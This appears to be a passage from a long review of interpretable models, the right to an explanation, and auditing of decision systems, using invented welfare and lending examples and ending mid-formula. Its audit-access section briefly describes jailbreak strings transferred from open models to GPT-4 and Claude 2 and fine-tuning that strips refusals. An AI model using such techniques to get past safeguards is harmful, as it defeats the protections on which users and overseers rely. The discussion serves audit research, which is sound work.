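The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova makes a broader objection in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a reply to Rudin, Wang and Coker. Chouldechova agrees that secrecy does harm but points out that risk scores only inform decisions. A judge has to weigh the risk against everything else in the case, with no equation for doing so. A judge who knows all three rules may still not know whether a prediction of a new charge should mean jail or just closer supervision. So a court would still need to examine how judges use the tool and what happens to defendants. Garrett and Rudin accept part of this, since they want the law to require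 validation as well as readability.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable model cannot perform better than the best model of any kind. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, cite a mathematical version of this argument. It shows that requiring readability may reduce performance, but not by how much, and on some data the reduction could be zero.

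Recent work on tables of data suggests that the loss of accuracy is often small. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable and compares it with XGBoost, a popular opaque method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The network matched XGBoost on two data sets and fell slightly short on three. It also beat older readable methods on nearly all the data sets, so those methods trailed XGBoost too. Rudin warns that researchers may tune their own invention more carefully than its rivals, so small differences in such comparisons prove little.

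In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real data sets. One of the strongest was the explainable boosting machine, which works like a scorecard but uses a curve for each input instead of fixed bands, so each year of age can add a different number of points to the total. No method was consistently best on the 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. Billa and colleagues did not test opaque methods, but they cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

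Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to a large organisation. If a lender handles a million applications a year, half a percentage point is 5,000 decisions.

Readable models lose much more accuracy on images, speech and language. The three-level tree for classifying digits is easy to follow but right only half the time, whereas neural networks get nearly all digits right. Language models have no readable equivalent. Rudin acknowledges that the choice of method matters for images and speech, but she hopes to make image models partly readable. Her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of the training photographs. One might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A person can see which parts matched and how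 much each match counted, but the judgement that two heads look alike still comes from a large neural network that nobody can follow.

### A defendant's right to a readable model

Garrett, a law professor at Duke, and Rudin turn her argument into a legal right. They say that judges have tolerated secret and unreadable systems partly because they assumed that such systems were more accurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's highest court allowed the use of COMPAS in sentencing without disclosure of how it worked. If opaque systems have no such advantage, the government has little to weigh against the defendant's rights. Garrett and Rudin would therefore make it justify any model that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot understand. They draw on three parts of American law:

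- Due process entitles defendants to a fair trial, and their lawyers can't properly challenge evidence that they don't understand.
- Equal protection forbids purposeful racial discrimination, which a government can more easily deny if nobody can read its model.
- The rules on expert evidence require proof that a method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably to the facts. A good average record does not prove that it worked in the case before the court.

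They propose a law that would require readable models for most police uses in criminal investigations. In 2024, they knew of no such proposal in the United States.

This right would do little harm where a short list of rules works well, but it would do more in forensic science. *From understanding to justifying* reports that most forensic fields have no statistical model that is both explainable and suitable for weighing evidence. In biometrics, the field that identifies people by physical traits, deep learning works very well and is less prone to bias than human experts. Garrett and Rudin seem willing to do without such systems. Several dozen American localities have stopped using facial recognition, which they consider appropriate when no readable version exists. But if a court excludes the model, it may have to rely on a human examiner who makes more mistakes.

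### Choosing openly between readable and accurate models

Like Rudin, Babic and Cohen distrust post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold." They imagine a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. The judge may never have thought about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, an explanation based on T-shirts would have fitted the decisions equally well.

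The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a bank need only give a legitimate ground for refusing a loan, even if something else produced the refusal. Babic and Cohen reply that the applicant needs the real ground to know what to change. They admit that human judges often cannot identify their own motives, and don't demand the impossible of them. But people can inspect a readable model's grounds, so Babic and Cohen think it reasonable to demand more of models than of people. This also answers the charge that critics of opaque models apply a double standard.

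They nevertheless oppose a general ban on opaque models. A rule with 10,000 inputs would not guide anyone, and a ban would make some medical and image-recognition tasks less accurate. It could also hold back technology while people are still learning which models work best. They would have the law favour readable models by default and allow opaque ones when there is evidence that they suit the task better. They would accept some loss of accuracy in allocating donor organs, and especially in criminal justice, so that people could see the reasons for a decision and appeal.

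Courts and regulators need to know how much accuracy is at stake when they choose between readable and opaque models. Rudin has suggested two rules that would help. The stricter one would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are. The milder rule is easier to defend because it bans nothing and still gives buyers a number to compare. But good readable models take skill and computing time to build, and a company that sells an opaque model has little reason to look hard for a simple rival. Somebody other than the seller would have to check that it had made a serious attempt.

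## The case that people are owed reasons, whatever the error rate

Rudin's proposals would allow an opaque model that clearly outperforms every readable one. Some philosophers would still object, because they think a person who loses a benefit or a job is entitled to the reason, however rarely the decision-maker errs. Some law already requires reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the duty to give reasons, which India's Supreme Court affirmed in 2010, applies to an official's decision whatever tool the official used. European data protection law arguably contains a right to an explanation.

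Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, divides the debate into arguments from outcomes and arguments from procedure. People who argue from outcomes judge a way of deciding by how often it gets the right result. They think a criminal trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and that defendants get lawyers because lawyers improve the results. London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma defend opaque models on roughly these grounds. People who argue from procedure think those affected by a decision should be able to put their case and influence what happens to them, even if the results would be the same without their involvement.

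### A benefit refused by mistake

Suppose a welfare agency uses an opaque model to decide 100,000 applications a year for a housing benefit, and the model is right 99 times in 100. With invented numbers:

| | Entitled | Not entitled |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 89,200 | 200 |
| Refused | 800 | 9,800 |

One of the 800 is a woman who lost her job in January. The agency's payroll data credit her with the wages of someone with the same name.

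She can do almost nothing with the accuracy figure. If anything, it hurts her, because an official who hears her complaint will assume she is probably wrong. The official would be overconfident, because the 1% error rate covers all applications, while 800 of the 10,600 refusals are mistakes, or about one in 13. Knowing this might encourage her to appeal, but it would equally encourage the 9,800 people the agency was right to refuse.

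An audit report might show that the agency wrongly refuses people with irregular work three times as often as others. A charity could use this to demand changes, and the woman could cite it when she asks someone to review her file. But the report wouldn't show that her own refusal was a mistake, and a mix-up of names may not fit any pattern the auditors looked for.

Compensation would repay the months she missed, though it might come too late to save her flat. To win it, she would have to prove that the refusal was wrong, even under strict liability. And if nobody finds the payroll error, the agency may refuse her again next year.

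Now suppose the agency tells her that it refused because she earned $2,400 in March at a warehouse. She has never worked there, and a letter from the warehouse would prove it.

A true reason can still be a poor guide if it is incomplete. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for American public housing whose assets exceed $100,000 and who also own a home they could live in. Either fact rules them out. A language model that wrote an explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed it would reduce its assets, reapply and get another refusal. Arunkumar V encoded the housing rules and checked every combination of circumstances they distinguish. Of the 2,292 combinations that led to refusal, 2,204 had at least two separate reasons, and fixing just one of them was never enough. (These are possible combinations, so they don't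 show how many real families are in this position.)

### Planning ahead and correcting mistakes

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy," the ability to represent your interests to people with power over you and to pursue your goals within their rules. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do neither. Nobody tells him the charge or the rules, so he could not have avoided the offence and cannot argue that he is innocent. Vredenburgh's modern example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced to identify weak teachers. The city used its scores in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers it fired could find no one to explain why.

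People need explanations to plan. Someone who wants to qualify for a job or a loan may have to take steps over several years, and must know which steps count. People also need explanations to correct mistakes, and Vredenburgh argues that planning depends on being able to correct them too. It makes little sense to spend two years qualifying for something if an error you can't correct may take it away. The argument covers institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid and in which some have authority over others, so it applies to a welfare office but not to a music recommendation.

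Vredenburgh argues that to correct a mistake, a person needs the relevant rule, the main reasons for it and an account of why it applies to their case. To plan, they need to know what generally produces the result they want, such as which habits help people repay loans. Vredenburgh does not ask for the model's arithmetic for either purpose, but thinks people should have free experts to help them. When Indiana automated its welfare system, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

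On this view, people are owed more than evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator. Vredenburgh points out that most people don't have such a father and would not have known what the test was supposed to measure or why using it might be wrong.

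The argument is weakest on whether agencies would have to give up complex models. Vredenburgh suggests that an agency can keep its complex model and explain decisions through a simpler one that imitates it. Rudin, and Babic and Cohen, distrust such imitations, and Vredenburgh accepts that simple rules will describe some models badly. In those cases, if the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, the right to an explanation forbids opaque procedures that keep people from learning how to meet their rules. An opaque procedure for deciding the housing benefit would be forbidden unless the agency found another way to give reasons.

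Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that such a right is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what its supporters want. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch a wrong decision, but think these cases are too rare to support a general right. The woman's case partly supports them. If the agency let applicants check the data it held on them, she could find the payroll error without learning anything about the model. But another of the 800 may find that every entry is correct and that the model still reached the wrong answer. As Buijsman says, people can agree on the facts and still dispute the reasoning behind a decision, but they have to know the reasoning to dispute it.

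Cordasco and Véliz object, in a 2026 *Journal of Business Ethics* article, that demanding full explanations can make decisions worse. When nobody can list the right criteria in advance, a decision-maker who may use only reasons that outsiders can check will choose less accurately. This is a serious problem in hiring, where a good manager may notice something that no job description mentions. It matters less in decisions about benefits, because the law has already set the conditions.

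### Reasons that did not move the official

Vredenburgh argues that applicants can benefit from hearing officials' stated reasons even if they aren't the real ones, because people can usually correct a mistake without knowing the official's motives. For example, the Australian government's software for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Seasonal workers appeared to have wages in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, so many received false debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debts were wrong without finding out how the agency had handled their cases.

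So a stated reason can be useful even if it is insincere. If an official dislikes the woman and writes that she earned too much, she can still overturn the refusal by proving that she didn't. This works only if she can check the stated reason and if a false reason invalidates the decision. It doesn't work if she did earn too much but the official overlooks the same fact in applicants he prefers. Vredenburgh accepts that statistics are better at exposing this kind of unfairness, and wants employers to justify their methods once a suspicious pattern appears. Giving people reasons therefore doesn't remove the need for audits.

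### Contesting a decision that nobody can explain

An agency may be unable to give any true reason for a decision. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, distinguishes "outward" transparency, such as honesty about a system's purpose and accuracy, from "functional" transparency about how it works inside. Organisations can achieve the outward kind by telling the truth. Where the functional kind is impossible, Walmsley tentatively proposes building systems whose outputs people can contest, since a person can challenge a decision as wrong without knowing how the system reached it.

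Walmsley describes three ways to do this. A human reviewer can treat the output as one piece of evidence among others. Developers can ask users during design whether the system's decisions seem accurate and fair. And the system can learn from successful challenges, much as a music service learns when a listener dislikes a song. He acknowledges that reviewers take time and have their own biases, and that a defendant has an incentive to say a risk score is too high. He suggests that the system might instead learn from how often parole boards override it.

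Being able to contest a decision helps most when an independent fact can settle the dispute. The woman could do well under this arrangement, because she knows that the benefit is for people with low incomes and a reviewer could look at her bank statements. A prisoner with a high risk score is in a worse position, because no document proves that he won't reoffend. Walmsley himself notes that an organisation can often find some plausible defence of a single decision.

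Learning from challenges also misses the errors that nobody challenges. If only 100 of the 800 appeal, the model will treat the other 700 refusals as correct, and the people who don't appeal may be those who most need help.

### Asking the government to justify the system

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that explaining individual decisions gives citizens much power. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), she considers counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Suppose a child protection agency tells parents that its model would recommend returning their child if they moved house and gave up alcohol. They would have little choice but to obey, and could not question why these changes mattered. The explanation would give them a way to get their child back, but it would also give the agency power over how they live.

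Disclosing technical details creates a different kind of dependence, because citizens, and often the officials who use the model, need experts to interpret the details. Those experts frequently work for the companies that build such systems. Pamuk thinks they then gain unaccountable influence over both the officials and the public.

Pamuk would have officials justify the whole system in public by saying what it is for, what they told it to optimise, how they trained it, and who gains and loses from it. Her best example is from 2020, when the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and assigned grades by formula. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. The government had chosen to limit grade inflation and keep the results close to past averages. Advice to each student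 on how to raise a grade would not have addressed that choice. Once the government explained its choice, the public could see who had lost out. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior official in the education department resigned. Pamuk says that the formula had broken no law, so people were judging it by their own standard of fairness.

The example is limited because the formula was not a learned model and people could follow it. But people can ask many of Pamuk's questions without understanding a model's parameters. In the housing example, the agency wrongly refuses four people for every one it wrongly approves. The public can ask why the agency accepts that ratio, and whether it would accept more overpayments to prevent some of the refusals.

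The answer won't help the woman pay her rent this month. A low error rate also makes protest harder. The students learned their grades together and had classmates with the same complaint, whereas the 800 are scattered and many don't know the agency made a mistake. Pamuk's proposal deals better with a bad policy than with a rare error, which a person still has to appeal individually.

### Letting the model help without letting it decide

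An agency could keep its model and have an official sign every refusal and write a reason for it. But if the official only approves what the model recommends, his signature and reason add no control over the decision.

Buijsman collects evidence that people often use accurate advice badly. In one experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the system and got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people who had no help. Others rely on advice too much. When 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and spent less time and effort. These studies weaken the outcome argument on its own terms, because a more accurate model doesn't guarantee more accurate decisions. They don't show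 that explanations would fix the problem, and Buijsman reports that the usual kinds made little difference, although explanations designed to make checking easier helped in a few studies.

His solution is to use opaque models where people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. One system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors then decide from the test results. A health insurer uses a model to approve claims that score well. Employees assess the rest without the model's help and pay a sizeable share of them.

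The welfare agency could copy the insurer. It would pay the 89,400 applicants the model approves and refer the other 10,600 to caseworkers, who would not see the score. The 200 people paid by mistake would be unlikely to demand an explanation. Each of the 800 would have her case considered by a person who could give reasons and change the decision.

Caseworkers might still guess that the model had doubts about every file they received, and refuse too readily. The agency could watch for this by checking how many applicants are approved. About 800 of the 10,600 applicants deserve the benefit, so an office that approved only 20 would effectively just be signing off refusals.

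This arrangement satisfies both kinds of argument if the caseworkers decide well. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque model gives better results even after allowing for how people use it, the outcome argument no longer counts against it. Suppose the caseworkers find all 800 but also approve 1,500 people who don't qualify. The agency would then make more mistakes than the model did, and anyone who wanted to keep the caseworkers would have to argue that giving people reasons and sparing them wrongful refusals was worth the money. That seems reasonable when a wrongful refusal can leave someone without a home. Accepting more mistakes would be much harder to defend in medicine if the extra mistakes were missed cancers.

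## The case for opening models to inspectors and not to the public

A lender or agency that uses an opaque model could let a few qualified inspectors examine it in confidence and publish only their conclusions. Companies already open their books to financial auditors on similar terms. Supporters think audits and liability work badly unless someone outside the organisation sees the model, the data and the records, but they don't think the public has to see them.

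### What the public can do with a published model

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way of holding computer systems to account, and several apply to learned models. An owner can hide what matters by disclosing too much, as when an organisation answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. The printed digit network would have this effect even if its owner meant well. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. If they find something wrong, they may have no power to change it.

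Experts can't always explain a model's errors either. When Google's photo application labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system but couldn't say exactly where the fault lay. Publishing a model also shows it at only one point in time. If a lender's model keeps learning from new data, the version that refused someone in March may no longer exist in June.

Inspectors with legal powers and time to read would ease the first group of problems, but they would be no more able than Google's engineers to find the cause of the gorilla labels. Ananny and Crawford therefore want people to study the software, data, staff and institutions together, rather than treat inspecting the model as the answer. They also want people to ask whether anyone understands a system well enough to justify using it.

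De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, starts with a proposal for full openness to everyone and tests it against four objections. One is privacy, since publishing the training data would expose the people in it. He would instead let individuals check their own entries and give an oversight body access to the whole database.

Another argument against public disclosure is gaming, which de Laat thinks harms some systems and improves others. If a travel site publishes how it ranks hotels, owners clean their rooms better, and guests benefit. A lender's model relies on signs that merely predict repayment. If it counts credit cards against applicants, they can cancel their cards without becoming more likely to repay. But an applicant who starts paying on time after learning that late payments lower their score has become a better borrower. So the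 risk of gaming justifies withholding particular inputs, but a lender that wants to withhold the whole model needs another reason.

The third objection is that companies would lose trade secrets. De Laat points out that firms have prospered while publishing their software, but he doubts that many lenders or their suppliers will agree to publish theirs. Companies might accept inspectors bound to secrecy as a compromise.

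De Laat's last objection is that publishing an opaque model explains very little, and neither does showing it to inspectors. He therefore wants models that people can read, or at least explanations after the fact, even if some accuracy is lost. He concludes that oversight bodies should see everything and the public normally should not. Each person affected should get a full explanation of the decision about them, which requires that somebody be able to explain it.

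### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the inspector gets | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs they submit | Measure error rates, compare groups, change one input at a time |
| Grey-box | Some internal figures, such as the probability the model gave each answer | See how close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | All the parameters and internal activity | Calculate which inputs push the model towards a fault, train it further, look for signs of what it has learned |
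| "Outside-the-box" | Training data, code, internal test results, other records | Trace a fault to bad data or a bad decision, and test what the company didn't |

These categories come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines the middle one, grey-box access, differently. There, a grey-box investigator is typically a company that runs somebody else's model and has its logs and instructions but not its parameters. A regulator who arrives after an accident typically has black-box access and needs the owner's cooperation to get more.

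*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This access works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. It also lets auditors test the system itself, so an auditor who sees a wrong refusal knows that the system produces them.

Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but think they aren't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the guesses can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also can't separate a model from the filters around it, so a chatbot may seem safe only because a filter caught the questions the auditor happened to ask.

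Most of their evidence comes from other researchers' experiments on image and language models. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose parameters were private, came from researchers who first developed them on openly available models. Some were nonsensical-looking strings of text that a person typing questions would be very unlikely to find. Other researchers took language models that refused harmful requests and almost entirely removed the refusals by training the models further on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can do the same can find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Researchers who examined widely used training data found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

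Internal access may also help auditors show that a fault is absent. For example, to check whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, an auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. An auditor with white-box access can also train a small program to predict, from the chatbot's internal activity, whether a user has revealed that they are conservative or liberal. If the predictions are no better than chance, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of conversations without pandering, although the program might also fail because it is too simple.

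These arguments support white-box access more strongly for chatbots than for credit models. People try hard to make chatbots misbehave, and they can type anything they like. Loan applicants fill in a form with a limited number of fields, and most applicants want the model to work normally.

Owners worry that inspectors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that inspectors can send their tests to the owner's computers, so that the parameters never leave, or work in a secure room on the owner's premises. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Remote testing still carries some risk, because someone could reconstruct the parameters from certain combinations of the model's internal figures. Casper and colleagues suggest that owners should be able to challenge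 a request and have a third party rule on it.

### Looking for a fault in one of 100,000 applications

Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses one application in 100,000 because of a hidden fault. An inspector with black-box access submits 10,000 applications, drawn at random from the same mix that the lender receives. The chance that none of them triggers the fault is

(1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

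So the inspector has about a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of triggering it, the inspector would need about 300,000 applications, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each. A clean result on 10,000 is still useful, because it makes a fault that affects more than about one application in 3,300 unlikely. But a lender with a million applications a year could make 300 such mistakes annually, and that would still be consistent with the clean result.

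Now suppose the fault began when the lender took over a smaller bank. Some of that bank's records had no account opening date, and the software filled in 1 January 1900. Few of those customers had repaid their loans, so the model learned to refuse anyone whose account seems to be more than a century old. An inspector with the training data could sort the accounts by age and notice the strange ones within minutes. A dozen test applications with the same date would confirm the fault. Asking whoever merged the records might be even quicker.

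An inspector who had the parameters but not the data would have to search. If the model is a neural network, the calculus that trained it can help. Training keeps the inputs fixed and adjusts the parameters, whereas the inspector keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the inputs:

new *x* = old *x* + *η* × (∂*R*/∂*x*)

Here *x* is an application, *R* is the model's score in favour of refusal and *η* is a small step size. The inspector starts with an application that the model approves and repeats the step until the model refuses it. The result might be an application with an absurdly old account, or one with huge debts that the lender is right to refuse. In the second case, the inspector has to start again from a different starting point.

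The method doesn't work on the many credit models that add up the outputs of decision trees, because their scores change in jumps and there is no slope to follow. But software could list every point where a tree divides applicants, and the inspector could ask why one tree divides them at an account age of 100 years.

In this example the data are more useful than the parameters. If the fault came from an unlucky combination of forty ordinary inputs, an inspector might not find it in either. But if the model wrongly refused one woman in ten, a few hundred queries would probably be enough to detect it. The access an inspector needs therefore depends on how rare a fault must be before people will tolerate it.

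### Time and dependence on the company

Inspectors also need time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, most outside evaluations should last at least 20 business days. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of Anthropic's language models, had about a week. Evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

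The code also requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access and minimal information for minor updates, and white-box access with comprehensive information for models far more capable than earlier ones. They find that access has improved in some recent evaluations, where evaluators had more time or could see the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But evaluators still tend to get limited information that they often can't verify.

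In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the companies that build the most advanced models, as well as the models. Auditors would see training records and the minutes of safety decisions, and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even good auditors have to take some things on trust.

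An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. Using the cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues designed, an inspector could publish a commitment to the exact model they examined, and the company could prove that it was still using that model.

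### Whether the public can trust the inspectors

Companies usually pay their own auditors and may prefer lenient ones. Casper and colleagues warn that auditors may then compete to be less strict. They mention that METR, a non-profit that tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, had close relationships with both companies and that the details were not public. Large companies can also influence the standards that auditors apply. A weak audit may be worse than none, because it gives people a false reason to trust the system.

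Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. In accounting, it took legislation to impose such rules. AI companies and the auditors they pay are unlikely to adopt equally strict ones voluntarily.

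Even an honest inspector may be unable to interpret what they see. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody can yet explain in detail how the most advanced models work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability so that it doesn't require an explainable model, but it also lists opacity among the main technical obstacles to auditing. White-box access still has some value without understanding. The search for the old accounts and further training to remove a chatbot's refusals both use the parameters without anyone knowing what they mean. How much more inspectors gain depends on how much of a model's internal workings can be interpreted.

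The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* (2021), an essay by Hannah Bloch-Wehba, objects to leaving information with auditors who can't share it. In 2013 Michigan hired private companies to automate its unemployment benefits, and the system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Bloch-Wehba argues that the public needs to know about such systems to decide whether to have them at all. People who live under police facial recognition often want the police to stop using it, not to explain how it works, and an inspector's finding that it is accurate doesn't address that demand.

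American public records laws are of limited help because they mostly don't cover private suppliers. Of 157 uses of AI that researchers found in federal agencies, nearly half came from commercial suppliers or partnerships with them. Bloch-Wehba argues that governments should favour suppliers who don't rely on trade secrecy, and make openness a condition of contracts. She cites a 2020 Washington State law that requires agencies to publish a report and hold at least three community meetings before using facial recognition. Helsinki and Amsterdam have begun to publish registers of the systems they use. New York City set up a task force on its automated systems in 2017, then refused to tell it which systems the city had.

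She concedes that most people couldn't make much use of the information themselves, but expects journalists and campaigners to learn how. ProPublica's work on COMPAS supports her, as does *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), which observes that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

Most of what Bloch-Wehba wants to publish is different from what de Laat wants to withhold. A city can announce that it has bought a model, what the model is for and how it performed in tests, without releasing anyone's records or the inputs that people could game. It is harder to decide who should control the inspectors' findings. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish summaries or redacted reports, and send the full versions to the company's leaders and sometimes to regulators. But a company that can choose what to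 redact can remove the findings the public most needs. The inspector could instead decide what to publish, and the company could ask a court to protect a particular trade secret.

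## Whether anyone, including the designer, can explain a model's output

An inspector with full access, a lender that owes an applicant reasons and an engineer who wants to fix a mistake all need to connect an output to whatever produced it. Feature attribution, a common kind of post-hoc explanation, estimates how much each input contributed to an output. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, and developers have begun to trace the models' internal calculations. Researchers have tested how faithful these explanations are, sometimes by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

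### Dividing an output among the inputs

Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. These methods treat the model's inputs as the team and its output as the winnings.

Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's debts and the age of her accounts, and estimates a 0.9 chance that she won't repay. Software that explains this estimate measures each input's contribution by removing that input. The model can't run with a blank input, so the software substitutes values from other people, called the reference group, and averages the outputs. The average is 0.5 when both inputs are replaced and 0.6 when either one is replaced alone.

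Her debts therefore add 0.1 if the software restores them first (from 0.5 to 0.6) and 0.3 if it restores them second (from 0.6 to 0.9). The average of these is 0.2, which is the Shapley value. Account age also gets 0.2, and the two shares add up to the gap of 0.4 between the applicant and the reference group. For any number of inputs *n*, the share of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

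The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. Here |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when the software restores only those inputs. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. Twenty inputs require more than a million averages, and the digit network's 784 would require about 10^236, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

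Now the lender compares the same woman with applicants under 25, all of whom have accounts as new as hers.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input restored | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Only her debts restored | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Only her account age restored | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Both restored | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share for debts | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share for account age | 0.2 | 0 |

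The model and the applicant are the same in both columns. A letter based on the first column would say that her new accounts did as much harm as her debts, while one based on the second would say that they did none. Both calculations are correct. The shares depend on whom the lender compares her with, which the formula doesn't determine.

### Why a share of the credit is a poor guide to change

An applicant usually wants to know what would happen if something about her were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Shapley values and some similar methods can be no better than guesswork for answering this question.

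Their proof covers methods with two properties that people had regarded as advantages, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if the shares always add up to the difference between the output and the reference group's average. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the real one.

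One input is enough to show the difficulty. These two invented models score applicants by their number of credit accounts, and a higher score is better:

| Accounts | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the reference case) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 5 (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Any complete method must give the applicant's accounts a share of +0.30 under both models, because 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Yet a sixth account would raise her score under Model 1 and lower it under Model 2. A share of zero can also be misleading, since someone with eight accounts gets zero under Model 2 but would score better with six.

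Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival. That conclusion may have been true, but it doesn't follow from the values.

The general theorem concerns someone who sees only the shares and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. Whatever rule the person uses, the fraction of rising models they identify correctly and the fraction of falling models they identify correctly add up to no more than 1 in the worst case. Someone who ignored the shares and answered "rising" 80% of the time would do equally well, with 0.8 and 0.2. The theorem requires a reference group that includes cases unlike the applicant, and a family of models flexible enough to bend between those cases and the applicant's. Neural networks are usually flexible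 enough. A model that only multiplies each input by a fixed weight can't bend, so its shares are reliable, but it can be understood largely without them.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tried the methods on eight standard data sets of tables and images, and found failures there too. They recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times with changed inputs. For the applicant with five accounts, that means entering six and looking at the score. Anyone with black-box access can do this, but it is less helpful to someone who has no particular change in mind and wants to know what the model relies on.

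### Saliency maps and the random network

Most of the well-known tests of attribution methods date from before 2025, and many of them used image models. For these models, the explanation is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each pixel gets brighter. Other methods modify this calculation to get a cleaner picture.

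Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a trained model should change if somebody destroys what the model has learned. Their illustration is a model with two inputs:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

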